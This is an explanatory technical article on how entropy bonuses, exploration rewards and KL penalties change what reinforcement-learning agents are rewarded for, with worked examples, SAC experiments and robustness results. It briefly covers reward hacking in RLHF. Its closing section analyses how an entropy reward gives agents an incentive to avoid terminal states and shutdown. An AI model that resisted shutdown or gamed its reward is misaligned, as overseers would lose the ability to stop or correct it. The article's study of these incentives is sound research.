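# Unintended incentives created by entropy bonuses, exploration rewards and KL penalties

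## What are entropy bonuses, exploration rewards and KL penalties?

Entropy bonuses, exploration rewards and KL penalties are terms that designers add to the reward in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. An entropy bonus increases the reward for random behaviour, and an exploration reward increases it for novelty or surprise. A KL penalty reduces the reward when the system departs from a reference model. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Designers seldom want randomness, novelty or conformity for its own sake. They add these terms to help train, for example, a robot to walk or a chatbot to answer well. But training optimises the total reward, so the extra term changes which behaviour scores best.

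### Policies, rewards and returns

A reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a number (the reward) and moves to a new state. Its policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network. An episode is one run from a starting state to a terminal state, after which no more reward arrives. The return is the sum of an episode's rewards, usually with later rewards discounted, as in r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

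*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length survey, illustrates these terms with a column of five cells. The top and bottom cells are terminal, the agent can move up or down, and the only reward is 1 for entering the bottom cell. If the agent starts in the middle, going straight down takes two steps and, with γ = 0.9, gives a return of 0.9. Going up one cell first and then down takes four steps and gives 0.9³, or about 0.73. If the task stays the same but γ is 1, both routes give a return of 1, so the objective doesn't favour the direct one. If γ is 0, the agent has no reason to prefer either direction from the middle, because the reward is more than one step away.

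### Why designers add terms

One reason is to encourage exploration. In the column of cells, an agent that moves at random soon finds the reward, but many tasks give no reward in almost every state. An agent that settles early on one way of acting may never find a better one.

Entropy bonuses are also used to make training more stable. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes deep reinforcement learning as brittle, with results that depend on meticulous tuning. It reports that its method, which combines a stochastic policy with an entropy term, performed very similarly across random seeds. *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Taricco, 2026) attributes part of the benefit to smoothing, because the value estimate for a state draws on several good actions rather than only the best one.

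A KL penalty, by contrast, keeps the policy close to behaviour that the designers already trust. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) points out that language models already have a great deal of ability when they enter reinforcement learning. Training can damage that ability, and runs that go wrong produce repeated text, sudden changes of language, or mathematics that is easy to follow but badly wrong.

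Eysenbach and Levine (2019) challenge the case for entropy in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* They object that standard reinforcement learning can also yield random policies, and that many researchers who train with an entropy term switch the randomness off when they evaluate. They also see no explanation of why solving "the wrong but smooth problem" that entropy creates should give a good solution to the original one.

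### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(π) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero for a policy that always takes the same action and highest, at log K, for one that chooses evenly among K actions. That maximum is 0.69 nats for two actions and 1.39 for four. For continuous actions, such as the force a motor applies, an integral replaces the sum and the entropy can be negative.

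A language model's basic action is choosing the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) therefore distinguishes the entropy of the next token from the entropy over complete responses. It also notes that low entropy means the model can predict its own continuations, which is not evidence that they are correct.

The KL divergence compares the policy with a reference policy π₀, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning:

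KL(π‖π₀) = Σₐ π(a|s) log [π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)]

It is zero when the two policies agree, and it is lopsided. Suppose there are two actions, the reference takes one of them 1% of the time, and the trained policy takes it half the time. The divergence is 1.61 nats. If instead the reference takes the action half the time and the trained policy 1% of the time, the divergence is only 0.64. Dropping the action altogether would raise that figure no further than 0.69, whereas the cost of taking up an action has no ceiling as its reference probability falls towards zero. (The names for the two directions are a trap. Lambert calls this one the reverse KL, while *Probe with Participation Trophies* calls the same quantity the forward KL.)

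### The three objectives

Each objective is the expected discounted sum of a score that the agent collects at every step.

| Objective | Score at each step | What the added term favours |
|---|---|---|
| Reward plus entropy | r + αH(π) | Spreading probability over many actions |
| Reward plus intrinsic reward | r + ηb | Whatever the bonus b measures, such as rarely tried actions |
| Reward minus KL | r − βKL(π‖π₀) | Acting as the reference policy would |

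The coefficients α, η and β set the strength of each term, and α is often called the temperature. An intrinsic reward is one that the learning system computes itself. A simple version is large when the agent has seldom tried an action in a given state and shrinks as the count rises, so the behaviour that scores best changes during training. Unlike action entropy, this bonus depends on where the agent has been. Taricco notes that a policy can be random at every step and still stay trapped in a small region of the state space.

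The entropy and KL objectives are closer than they look. Splitting the logarithm in the KL formula gives

−β KL(π‖π₀) = β H(π) + β Σₐ π(a|s) log π₀(a|s)

A KL penalty of strength β equals an entropy bonus of the same strength plus a reward of β log π₀(a|s) for each action, where π₀ is the reference policy. That reward is close to zero for actions with a high probability under the reference policy and becomes more negative as the probability falls. With β = 0.5, the reward is −0.005 for an action with a reference probability of 99% and −2.3 for one with 1%.

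If the reference is uniform over K actions, the second term is a constant and only the entropy bonus remains. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) therefore treats maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the usual name for the reward-plus-entropy objective, as a special case of KL-regularized reinforcement learning. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty encourages random exploration when the reference is uniform and preserves existing behaviour when the reference is pretrained. The constant doesn't affect a single choice, but it can matter when the agent controls how long an episode lasts, because a bonus at every step changes the value of continuing. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) call this effect reward inflation in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*.

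### The best policy for a single choice

Suppose the agent makes one choice and the episode ends. The KL objective is then to maximise Σₐ π(a)r(a) − β Σₐ π(a) log[π(a)/π₀(a)], subject to the probabilities summing to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution by adding a multiplier λ for the constraint and setting the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero.

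r(a) − β(log[π(a)/π₀(a)] + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(a) gives

π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The best policy is the reference, reweighted by the exponential of the reward. With a uniform reference, π₀ cancels out, and the entropy objective gives a probability proportional to exp(r(a)/α).

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a second proof by rewriting the objective as β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). The KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the unique maximum, and any other policy π scores lower by β KL(π‖π*).

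Suppose there are two actions, with rewards 1 and 0. Under an entropy bonus with α = 0.5, the better action gets weight exp(2) ≈ 7.39 and the worse one gets weight 1, so the best policy takes the better action about 88% of the time. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.5 and a reference policy that takes the better action 1% of the time, the weights are 0.01 × 7.39 and 0.99, so the best policy takes the better action about 7% of the time.

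| Coefficient (α or β) | Better action, entropy bonus | Better action, KL penalty with 1% reference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 60% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

These are the optima, so more training would not change them. Under the KL penalty with β = 0.5, a policy that always took the better action would score 1 − 0.5 log 100, or about −1.3, while the reference policy scores 0.01. The optimal policy depends only on the ratio of reward to coefficient, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving α or β, and interpreting a coefficient requires knowing the scale of the rewards.

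Some designers use an entropy bonus and a KL penalty together. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) does so to stabilise a contest in which one language model writes faulty reasoning steps and another tries to detect them. By the same calculus, the entropy bonus flattens the reference as well as the final policy. With a coefficient of 0.25 on each term, the final policy depends on the square root of the reference probabilities, and the better action in the example gets 43%, compared with 7% under a KL penalty of 0.5 alone.

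When the agent observes the full state, standard reinforcement learning always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. Eysenbach and Levine observe that with an entropy bonus, every action keeps some probability. With a KL penalty, every action that the reference policy ever takes also keeps some probability, but an action with zero probability under the reference stays at zero, however much reward it would bring.

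### Entropy cost and entropy reward

Over many steps, the formula has the same form, but the estimated return from each action replaces the immediate reward. Much depends on whether that estimate includes future entropy. Yu and colleagues distinguish two uses of entropy that most work treats as one. An entropy cost keeps the current choice from becoming too certain but isn't included in the estimate of future return. An entropy reward is added to the return, so a state has a higher value if the agent can act randomly there.

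Unlike an entropy cost, an entropy reward makes an agent plan for future randomness. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors that both lead to the same prize after one more move. There is one possible move behind the left door and four behind the right, all equally good. Under an entropy cost, the doors have equal value and the agent takes each half the time. Under an entropy reward without discounting, the right door is worth an extra α log 4, and the best policy takes it 80% of the time for any positive α.

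Haarnoja and colleagues' soft actor-critic algorithm uses entropy both as part of the reward and as a term in the policy's loss. PPO, which is common in language-model training, uses it only as a loss term, if at all. Both practices are called an "entropy bonus", so an argument about what the bonus makes an agent seek may hold for only one of them.

### Incentives, proxies and language models

A training objective creates an incentive for a behaviour when it scores that behaviour above the alternatives. The trained system need not represent the behaviour as a goal. In the two-door example, the objective scores the right door higher whether or not anything in the agent represents "more options". The reward in training is usually a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for what the designers want. Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward in ways that do not serve the designers' aim. In an example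 from *Reinforcement Learning*, an agent that earns a small extra reward for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly without trying to win the match.

Language models are trained against two main kinds of proxy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model is trained to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to score well on the reward model. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), which became the template for this method, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning, according to Lambert. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the output, for example by comparing an answer with the known one or running tests on code. A checker is harder to exploit than a reward model, but passing a test is still only a proxy for a program being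 correct. Researchers use the term overoptimisation for cases where the proxy keeps rising while true quality falls.

RLHF usually treats the whole response as one action and applies no discounting, so the single-choice formula applies, with π₀ as the starting model's distribution over complete responses. The formula also has a Bayesian reading in which π₀ is the prior. No one can list every possible response, so training only approximates the optimum. It estimates the KL term by sampling text from the current model and subtracting the text's log-probability under π₀ from its log-probability under the current model. These differences add up over the tokens of a response, and a cap on the total is called a KL budget.

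### From control theory to chatbots

Entropy entered this field to resolve an ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, not to encourage exploration. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system watches an expert and infers the reward behind the behaviour, but many rewards fit the same demonstrations. The maximum-entropy version, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, picks the most random distribution of behaviour that matches the demonstrations. Todorov, Toussaint and Rawlik brought related ideas into optimal control over the next few years. Soft actor-critic followed in 2018 and learned simulated tasks as difficult as controlling a humanoid with 21 action dimensions, on which earlier methods of its type had struggled. A later version adjusts α automatically to keep the policy's entropy near a target.

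KL control of text generators has a separate and slightly shorter history. Lambert traces it to Jaques and colleagues, who applied it to sequence-generation models in 2017 and to dialogue in 2020, before RLHF made it routine. The November 2026 edition of Lambert's book still describes a KL term as part of most RLHF implementations. Meanwhile, RLVR has brought entropy back into language-model training. Its updates can quickly concentrate probability on a narrow set of answers, and Taricco writes that token entropy has become a warning sign and a target for intervention as well as a bonus.

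## When does an entropy bonus distort the task, and when does it help?

An entropy reward makes each extra step worth more, so an agent may delay finishing an episode. It also raises the value of states where many actions work, relative to states that require one exact action. Both effects can make the wrong behaviour score best, but they can also make a policy more robust when conditions change. Most of the evidence comes from soft actor-critic (SAC).

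### Reward inflation

Reward inflation arises because the agent collects the entropy reward at every step until the episode ends. Yu and colleagues isolated this effect in a small task called SimpleChain, which has five nodes in a row, numbered 0 to 4. The agent starts at node 0, moves left or right, and loses 0.05 reward per step until it reaches node 4, where the episode ends. The best policy is to move right four times. Each action is a number between −1 and 1, and only values of 0.8 or above move the agent right.

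A policy that picks uniformly from this range has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. It goes right one time in ten and would need about 9,200 steps on average to reach the end. With α = 0.2, the score at each step is

−0.05 + 0.2 × 0.69 ≈ +0.09

so wandering about has become profitable. At the discount factor in the experiment, 0.99, collecting this amount for ever is worth about 8.9. On the task reward alone, never finishing is worth −5, and going straight to the end costs at most 0.2.

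The score per step changes sign at an α of about 0.07, where α ln 2 = 0.05. Above that value, a uniformly random policy's total score rises with every step of delay. The threshold depends on the size of the task reward. It also depends on the number of action dimensions, because entropy adds up across them. A robot with 21 motors, each with a range of −1 to 1, can reach an entropy of 14.6 nats, which gives a bonus of 2.9 per step at α = 0.2.

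With continuous actions, an entropy bonus can also give the agent a reason to end the episode early, because entropy can be negative. A uniform choice over a range of width w has entropy ln w, which is negative when w is less than 1. For example, if a motor accepts values from −0.1 to 0.1, the highest possible entropy is ln 0.2, or about −1.6 nats. If the task gives a reward of 0.1 for every step that a machine stays upright, and the entropy coefficient α is 0.2, each step scores at best about 0.1 − 0.32 = −0.22, so the agent does better to fall over early. A change of units alone can cause this, because expressing the same action in units ten times as large lowers its entropy by 2.3 nats. With discrete actions, entropy is never negative, so the bonus can't reduce the value of continuing.

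The effect depends on whether a policy can end the episode early. Yu and colleagues also ran a version of SimpleChain in which node 4 was an ordinary node where the agent could stay. SAC then learned the best policy, spending 47 of the 50 steps in each run at node 4. If no policy can end the episode early, a constant bonus per step adds the same total to every policy. Other per-step bonuses can inflate rewards in the same way, though potential-based shaping, which bases the bonus on the difference in a score between successive states, is designed to avoid this.

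### Two remedies and a walking robot

Yu and colleagues tested two changes to SAC. SACLite drops the entropy reward and keeps only the entropy cost. SACZero keeps the entropy reward but subtracts its running average, so a typical step adds nothing. On SimpleChain with α fixed at 0.2, both variants learned to finish, while ordinary SAC made almost no progress and its estimate of future return kept climbing.

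The problem also appeared in a more natural task, in which a simulated two-legged robot walks to a distant goal. The robot earns up to 300 points, spread evenly along the way, and loses 100 if it falls, which ends the episode. The researchers trained it with SAC, starting α at 1 and letting it adjust automatically. Just after one million training steps, the robot began to do the splits and stay in place. Most episodes then ran to the 1,600-step limit, accumulating entropy reward throughout. This reward decayed at about 1.2 million training steps as α fell. At two million, the bonus was very small, but the policy was still recovering.

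The penalty for falling also encourages the robot to stay still, so the splits alone don't prove that entropy was responsible. The comparison with the two variants is better evidence, because they faced the same penalty and soon stopped this kind of behaviour.

| Tasks | Can an episode end early? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Walking on ordinary terrain | Yes | Both variants beat SAC |
| Walking with pits and stairs | Yes | SACLite does best, ahead of SACZero |
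| Four robot-arm tasks | No | SACLite is far ahead of SAC on pushing and on pick-and-place; SACZero matches SACLite on pushing but trails it on sliding and pick-and-place |
| Four standard locomotion tasks | In three of the four | All three methods are close |
| Eight DeepMind control tasks | No | SACLite is far ahead of SAC on three and about equal on the rest; SACZero is no better than SAC |
| Six navigation tasks with a safety limit | No | SAC learns more slowly, and on the pushing tasks it still breaks the limit after five million steps |

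Yu and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures in tasks without an early ending, which reward inflation can't explain. The first is that the average entropy reward keeps changing while α adjusts, so the value estimate has to keep changing too. SACZero removes this drift, which would explain its success on the pushing task. The second is that entropy differs from state to state, which obscures the task reward. Subtracting an average doesn't remove those differences. In the example of the two doors that lead to the same prize, the door with four moves behind it would still be worth more than the door with one.

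In 2018, Schulman and colleagues compared both uses of entropy on six Atari games and found the entropy reward no worse than the entropy cost alone, and possibly better. The later and larger study by Yu and colleagues doesn't show that the entropy reward always does harm, since the locomotion results are nearly identical with and without it. But the study provides little evidence of a benefit that would justify the risk.

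### What automatic tuning does and does not cure

On SimpleChain, automatic tuning of α eventually fixed the problem, and SAC reached a perfect success rate. It took longer than the two variants because α had to fall far enough to make finishing worthwhile, and entropy inflated the value estimate in the meantime.

Lowering the initial α solves only part of the problem. Starting at 0.1 instead of 1 sometimes helped SAC, for example on the ordinary walking task and a spacecraft-landing task. But it hurt SACLite on the rough terrain and SACZero in a car-racing task, where a policy needed more exploration early on. By the time automatic tuning has made α small, the policy also explores very little, and it may be unable to unlearn the behavior it learned from the entropy reward.

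*Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani, 2025) found a similar pattern with discrete actions, where SAC had a poor record. The experiments used separate coefficients for the entropy cost and the entropy reward. Setting the entropy reward's coefficient to zero, while still tuning the entropy cost's coefficient automatically, brought large gains across 20 Atari games. Scores were scaled so that random play gets 0 and a human player gets 1, then averaged after discarding the highest and lowest quarters of the results. This version scored 0.92, compared with 0.78 for DQN, a standard method that learns action values, and 0.68 for PPO.

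In a further test, SAC with both uses of entropy also performed well when the researchers picked a fixed α for each game, so the entropy reward was workable in these games with careful tuning. Automatic tuning, which was meant to save the work of picking α by hand, made it perform badly.

When both uses of entropy were removed and the policy was updated once per step, it quickly became almost deterministic and the score fell to about zero. Ten updates per step did not fix this for SAC, but they did for related methods that also penalise moving too far from the previous policy. Entropy regularisation was therefore useful, but another form of regularisation could replace it. Asad and colleagues also prove that separating the coefficients weakens a theoretical guarantee, because their bound on the distance from the best entropy-regularised policy includes a term proportional to the gap between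 the two coefficients. This matters little to a designer who wanted to maximise the task reward rather than the entropy-regularised objective.

Even so, the entropy reward remains standard. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues, 2026) compared six alternatives to SAC's usual value estimate on 14 tasks, and all six include future entropy. Some of them add up the rewards from several actual steps before relying on an estimate, so they also add up several entropy terms. In 2021, Kozuno and colleagues found that these terms destabilised training, and they kept only the last one. Kleuker and colleagues kept them all and still improved on ordinary SAC, most clearly with continuous actions. They did not test a version without the entropy reward, so their results do not show whether it contributed anything.

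### Tasks that need precise actions

A drone close to losing control may have only a narrow range of actions that let it recover. Once it can no longer recover, every action is about equally bad, so the policy can act randomly without doing much worse. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) argues that an entropy reward can therefore favour the unrecoverable state.

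In their smallest example, an agent takes two actions, each a number between −1 and 1. A negative first action leads to a good state, and any other leads to a bad one. In the good state, a second action between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1, and any other earns −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. To maximize reward, the agent should go to the good state and then choose an action between −0.1 and 0.1.

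With an entropy reward, the value of a state under the best policy is α log ∫ exp(Q(a)/α) da, where Q(a) is the return that follows action a. For α = 1, the two states are worth

- good state: log(0.2 × e¹ + 1.8 × e⁻²⁰) ≈ −0.61
- bad state: log(2 × e⁻¹) ≈ −0.31

Discounting by 0.99 turns these values into −0.60 and −0.30, so the bad state looks better. Its reward is 2 lower, but it allows ln 2 − ln 0.2 = 2.3 nats more entropy. The two states would be ranked correctly for any α below about 0.87.

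The exact optimum at α = 1 would choose the bad state 57% of the time, and SAC did worse in practice. Its policy was a single bell-shaped distribution over actions whose centre settled in the middle of the wrong half, and almost every episode ended with the loss of 1. PPO, which Zhang and colleagues ran without an entropy bonus, learned to choose the good state.

Both routes take the same number of steps, so reward inflation does not affect their order. SACZero's remedy would therefore subtract the same average from both and fail to change that order. SACLite's remedy would work because, without future entropy, the two states are worth about 1 and −1.

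Zhang and colleagues also prove that any task with continuous actions can be modified so that the best policy under the entropy objective earns as little as the worst policy in the original task, while the policy that earns the most task reward stays the same. They place a new state between a chosen state and each state that could follow it. In the new state, part of the action range leads on as before and the rest leads to a dead end. By adjusting the size of the two parts and the reward at the dead end, they can make the best policy under the entropy objective follow any distribution at the chosen state. They reach the worst case by doing this at every state. However, the proof relies on states added to cause the distortion, and it doesn't estimate how often real tasks contain similar ones.

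Their experiments on six simulated control tasks suggest that some do. SAC did worse than PPO at keeping a fast vehicle on a track, flying a quadrotor along a path and controlling a four-legged robot. It did better at balancing a two-link arm, getting around a wall and making a one-legged robot hop. SAC also learned to fly the quadrotor when the physics was simplified, but it failed every time it had to control all four rotors independently, whereas PPO succeeded.

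SAC and PPO differ in much more than entropy, so comparing them can't show whether entropy caused the difference in performance. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a second value estimate on the same data without the entropy reward. At one point, when the vehicle was about to leave its track, the estimate with entropy gave a higher value to steering further away. The estimate without it gave a higher value to braking and steering back, as PPO had learned to do. The policy improved on both the vehicle and the quadrotor when it used the estimate without entropy wherever the two disagreed strongly. Automatic tuning of α helped on some of the hard tasks, but SAC still did not overtake PPO. The tuning sets one α for all states, while these tasks need precision only at particular moments.

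The same distortion explains some of SAC's successes. In the hopping task, the entropy reward favoured leaning forward, a risky move whose estimated value without that reward was lower at that stage of training. Leaning forward made faster hopping possible. PPO got stuck in front of the wall because moving towards it brought an immediate reward, while SAC found the way round. An entropy reward thus helps when an action that looks worse at first leads to a better result and the agent can recover from a mistake.

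### When randomness makes a policy robust

The strongest theoretical case for the entropy reward is that it can help when conditions change after training. A policy that has learned many ways to reach a goal may still have one left when something blocks its usual route. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves a worst-case version of this idea. In this setting, a policy is robust if it still scores well after an adversary has looked at it and picked the worst reward function, or the worst rule for how the environment responds, from a permitted set.

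For changes in reward, they prove that the entropy objective with α = 1 equals the worst-case return over a certain set of rewards. The worst reward in that set is r(a) − log π(a), which adds least to the actions the policy takes most often. Suppose two actions have training rewards of 2 and 1. A policy that almost always takes the better action is guaranteed about 2. The best policy under the entropy objective takes it 73% of the time and is guaranteed 2.31, because an adversary choosing the reward can't target a single action. With discrete actions, −log π(a) is never negative, so the worst case is no lower than the training reward, and the guarantee doesn't cover arbitrary cuts in reward.

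The result for changed dynamics has more conditions. The reward r must be positive, and the environment's own transitions must have finite entropy, which excludes perfectly deterministic physics with continuous states. The designers must also train on a different, "pessimistic" reward:

(1/T) log r(s,a) + H[s′ | s,a]

Here T is the length of the episode and H[s′ | s,a] is the entropy of the next state. The second term is constant if the environment is equally noisy everywhere. Otherwise, computing it requires a model of the dynamics. Under these conditions, maximising the entropy objective raises a lower bound on the worst-case score for r. The proof does not show that a policy is robust with respect to the reward it was trained on, although most people who use SAC train directly on the reward they care about.

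The size of the permitted disturbance grows with the policy's entropy, and experiments support this. When Eysenbach and Levine knocked a puck sideways during a pushing task, only the policy with the largest entropy coefficient coped with the larger knocks. In a peg insertion task, they moved the hole to the worst position within a given distance. SAC and an algorithm without an entropy bonus both handled small shifts, but only SAC handled shifts of 1.5 to 2 cm, and neither handled larger ones. Adding plain noise to a deterministic policy worked less well. In a navigation task, the noise got the agent round a new obstacle but also pushed it into low-reward areas, whereas SAC's policy became random only where there was room for it.

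This kind of robustness therefore requires a large coefficient, which also worsens reward inflation and imprecision. So it matters whether the entropy reward is necessary. Yu and colleagues repeated the navigation test with SACLite, adding an L-shaped obstacle only after training. Over 500 episodes, SACLite averaged 9.68 and SAC averaged 9.46. A perfect score without the obstacle would be about 10.3. SACLite also held up under the worst-case rewards from the theorem. Yu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and they tested changed dynamics on only one map. But the results suggest that acting randomly during training is enough for robustness, even if the agent never counts future randomness as value.

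*Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin, 2025) supports this with a different algorithm. The researchers trained PPO, which adds entropy to the policy loss but not to the reward, to control two chaotic systems. They reduced the entropy coefficient to zero over the first quarter of training, so every policy had the same objective for the remaining three quarters. The policies that had started with an entropy bonus still lost less performance when the researchers added noise to their observations. This benefit kept growing with the initial coefficient on one system but reversed at the highest setting on the other, so more entropy isn't always safer, even when it is only in the loss.

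Randomness can also be right when the goal is uncertain. In their 2019 paper, Eysenbach and Levine consider an agent that keeps trying until it succeeds but doesn't learn from its failures. Suppose a cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.8 and in the right jar with probability 0.2. An agent that always looks left will never find the cookie in one case out of five. The policy with the fewest expected attempts picks each jar in proportion to the square root of its probability. It looks left two times in three and needs 1.8 attempts on average. The entropy objective gives this policy if the reward for each jar is half the logarithm of its probability. With some other reward, it would solve a different problem, and designers seldom derive rewards from explicit beliefs about the goal.

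Future entropy has a more direct role in one kind of robustness, which is keeping the agent away from states it must never enter. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks with such states. Next to a cliff in a grid world, only three of the four moves are safe, so a safe policy's entropy there is at most ln 3 = 1.10 nats, compared with ln 4 = 1.39 elsewhere. An entropy reward therefore lowers the relative value of the cliff edge before the agent gets near it. As α increased, the agent's most likely path moved further from the cliff and took longer to reach the target.

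Massiani and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulated robots. They rewarded a pendulum for leaning towards 40° and penalised it for tipping past 90°. With a higher entropy weight α, the pendulum stayed closer to upright and withstood stronger disturbances to its actions. The penalty has to grow with α, because a large enough entropy reward outweighs any fixed penalty and makes the policy less safe. Their algorithm uses entropy as both a reward and a cost, so the experiments don't show how much of the protection the cost alone would have given.

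The paper also advises against gradually lowering α during training if robustness is the aim, although lowering it limits the damage from reward inflation. In its experiments with a one-legged hopping robot, some training runs at high α produced a robot that hopped forward, and others produced one that stood still and collected the reward for staying upright. The paper describes standing still as arguably the most robust behaviour, but it does not complete the task.

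## Does an entropy bonus make an agent keep its options open and avoid shutdown?

An entropy reward gives an agent an incentive to avoid shutdown, because an agent that can no longer act earns no more of that reward. This is easiest to see when entropy is the only reward. The strength of the incentive depends on the entropy coefficient, the time left and the task reward, and it is small in most practical training. An entropy cost doesn't create this incentive, because it ignores future entropy.

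### Agents with no reward except entropy

In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) propose the maximum occupancy principle, a theory of behaviour for animals and artificial agents. An agent that follows it has no task and is rewarded for taking unlikely actions and reaching unlikely states. Food matters only because it supplies the energy to keep moving. They justify using entropy by proving that if less likely paths score higher, the score changes smoothly with probability, and the scores of successive steps add up, then a path with probability p must score in proportion to −log p.

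The value of a state under the best policy is

V(s) = α log Σₐ exp([ω H(s′|s,a) + γ E V(s′)] / α)

The sum runs over the actions available in s, and E V(s′) is the average value of the next state. The entropy of the next state, H(s′|s,a), is weighted by ω and is zero when moves are deterministic. With deterministic moves, if k actions all lead to states of value v, the value of s is α log k + γv. An extra action therefore raises the value of s even if that action leads to a state no better than the others.

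Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 and α = 1 faces three doors. The first leads to a region where it always has four actions, the second to a region where it always has two, and the third to a terminal state where it can only stay. The value of the first region satisfies V = log 4 + 0.9V, so V is 13.9. The second region is worth 6.9 and the terminal state 0. The best policy takes the doors in the ratio 4⁹ to 2⁹ to 1, so it enters the terminal state about once in 263,000 attempts. These odds are the same for any α because there is no task reward to weigh against the entropy. With an entropy cost alone, the agent would take each door a third of the time.

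Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe this as an implicit survival instinct. It doesn't require a separate penalty for dying, but the agent must stop earning entropy reward once it reaches a terminal state. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), which extends the principle to agents that can't observe everything, therefore sets the value of every terminal state to zero, whatever the agent believes about what it can't observe.

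### How much task reward cancels the incentive

Once there is a task reward, α determines how much reward a unit of entropy is worth. In the four-action region, a penalty of α log 4 per step exactly cancels the entropy bonus. Designers could instead give the agent a one-time reward for choosing the terminal state. That reward has to match the total discounted entropy bonus the agent gives up, so it grows with the planning horizon.

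| α | Cost per step that cancels the entropy | One-off payment for stopping, γ = 0.9 | One-off payment for stopping, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 12.5 | 137 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 2.5 | 27 |
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.12 | 1.4 |

At these amounts, stopping and entering the four-action region have equal value under the best policy. The per-step amount doesn't depend on the discount factor, and it also applies to agents that maximise their average reward per step without discounting. *A general Markov decision process formalism for action-state entropy-regularized reward maximization* (Grytskyy, Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote, 2023) analyses that case.

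### Food, predators and falls

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues computed the policy that maximizes action entropy alone, with a discount factor of 0.99, in a grid world with four rooms. Each room has 5 × 5 cells and food in its far corner. The agent has nine moves, including standing still, but fewer next to a wall. It uses one unit of energy per step, can store 100, and dies at zero. When each visit to food gave 10 units, the agent built up a reserve and then roamed through all four rooms over 50,000 steps. When its energy was low, it headed for food with almost no randomness, because eating would let it take many more random steps later.

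The researchers compared the entropy agent with an agent that earned 1 for every step alive, plus a food reward 100,000 times smaller. They made this second agent act at random 45% of the time, the highest rate at which it survived as long as the entropy agent. It still spent most of its time near one food source. A third agent, which always moved at random, soon starved. Since the entropy agent and the survival-reward agent both avoided death, the comparison is evidence that entropy changes how an agent spends its time, but not that it protects an agent better than a direct reward for survival.

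The entropy agent was not especially cautious either. In a pole-balancing task, an episode ended if the pole leaned more than 36° or the cart reached the edge of its track. The agent rewarded for survival kept the pole nearly upright, while the entropy agent swung it widely from side to side. In another task, the agent was a mouse that had to get past a cat to reach food, and the entropy agent risked capture when it was close to starving.

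In these tasks the researchers computed the best policy directly from the known rules of the environment. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot using SAC with no task reward, ending the episode if the robot fell or its body rose too high. The robot learned to keep its balance and walk around. This is the best evidence that the incentive also affects policies learned through training.

Rewarding the entropy of the next state can make an agent less likely to survive. In one version of the four rooms, every action in the bottom-right room moved the agent to a random neighbouring cell. The larger the weight ω, the more time the agent spent there, much as a curious agent gets stuck in the noisy-TV problem. A longer planning horizon reduced the attraction, because the agent couldn't reliably reach food from inside the room. When the researchers made half of the pole-balancing track noisy,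 the agent's attraction to the noise could shorten its life considerably.

### Why a KL penalty behaves differently

A KL penalty removes the preference for states with many actions. If the reference policy chooses evenly among the |A(s)| actions available in a state, then

−KL(π‖π₀) = H(π) − log |A(s)|

The maximum is zero in every state, however many actions there are. The same holds for other reference policies, because their probabilities sum to 1. In the value equation, the sum over actions becomes an average weighted by the reference policy, and adding actions doesn't raise an average. With no task reward, the best policy copies the reference. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tried this in the four rooms with a uniform reference, and the agent wandered at random and soon died.

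They note an exception for a reference that spreads its probability over the same fixed list of actions everywhere, including unavailable ones. The subtracted term is then a constant, and the preference for many actions returns. They find such a reference hard to justify. Even with it, the preference for survival returns only if the penalty still applies after the agent shuts down. The table shows this for the three doors, with γ = 0.9 and both coefficients set to 1.

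| What follows | Entropy reward | KL penalty, reference uniform over available actions | KL penalty, reference uniform over four actions everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four actions for ever | 13.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Two actions for ever | 6.9 | 0 | −6.9 |
| One action for ever | 0 | 0 | −13.9 |
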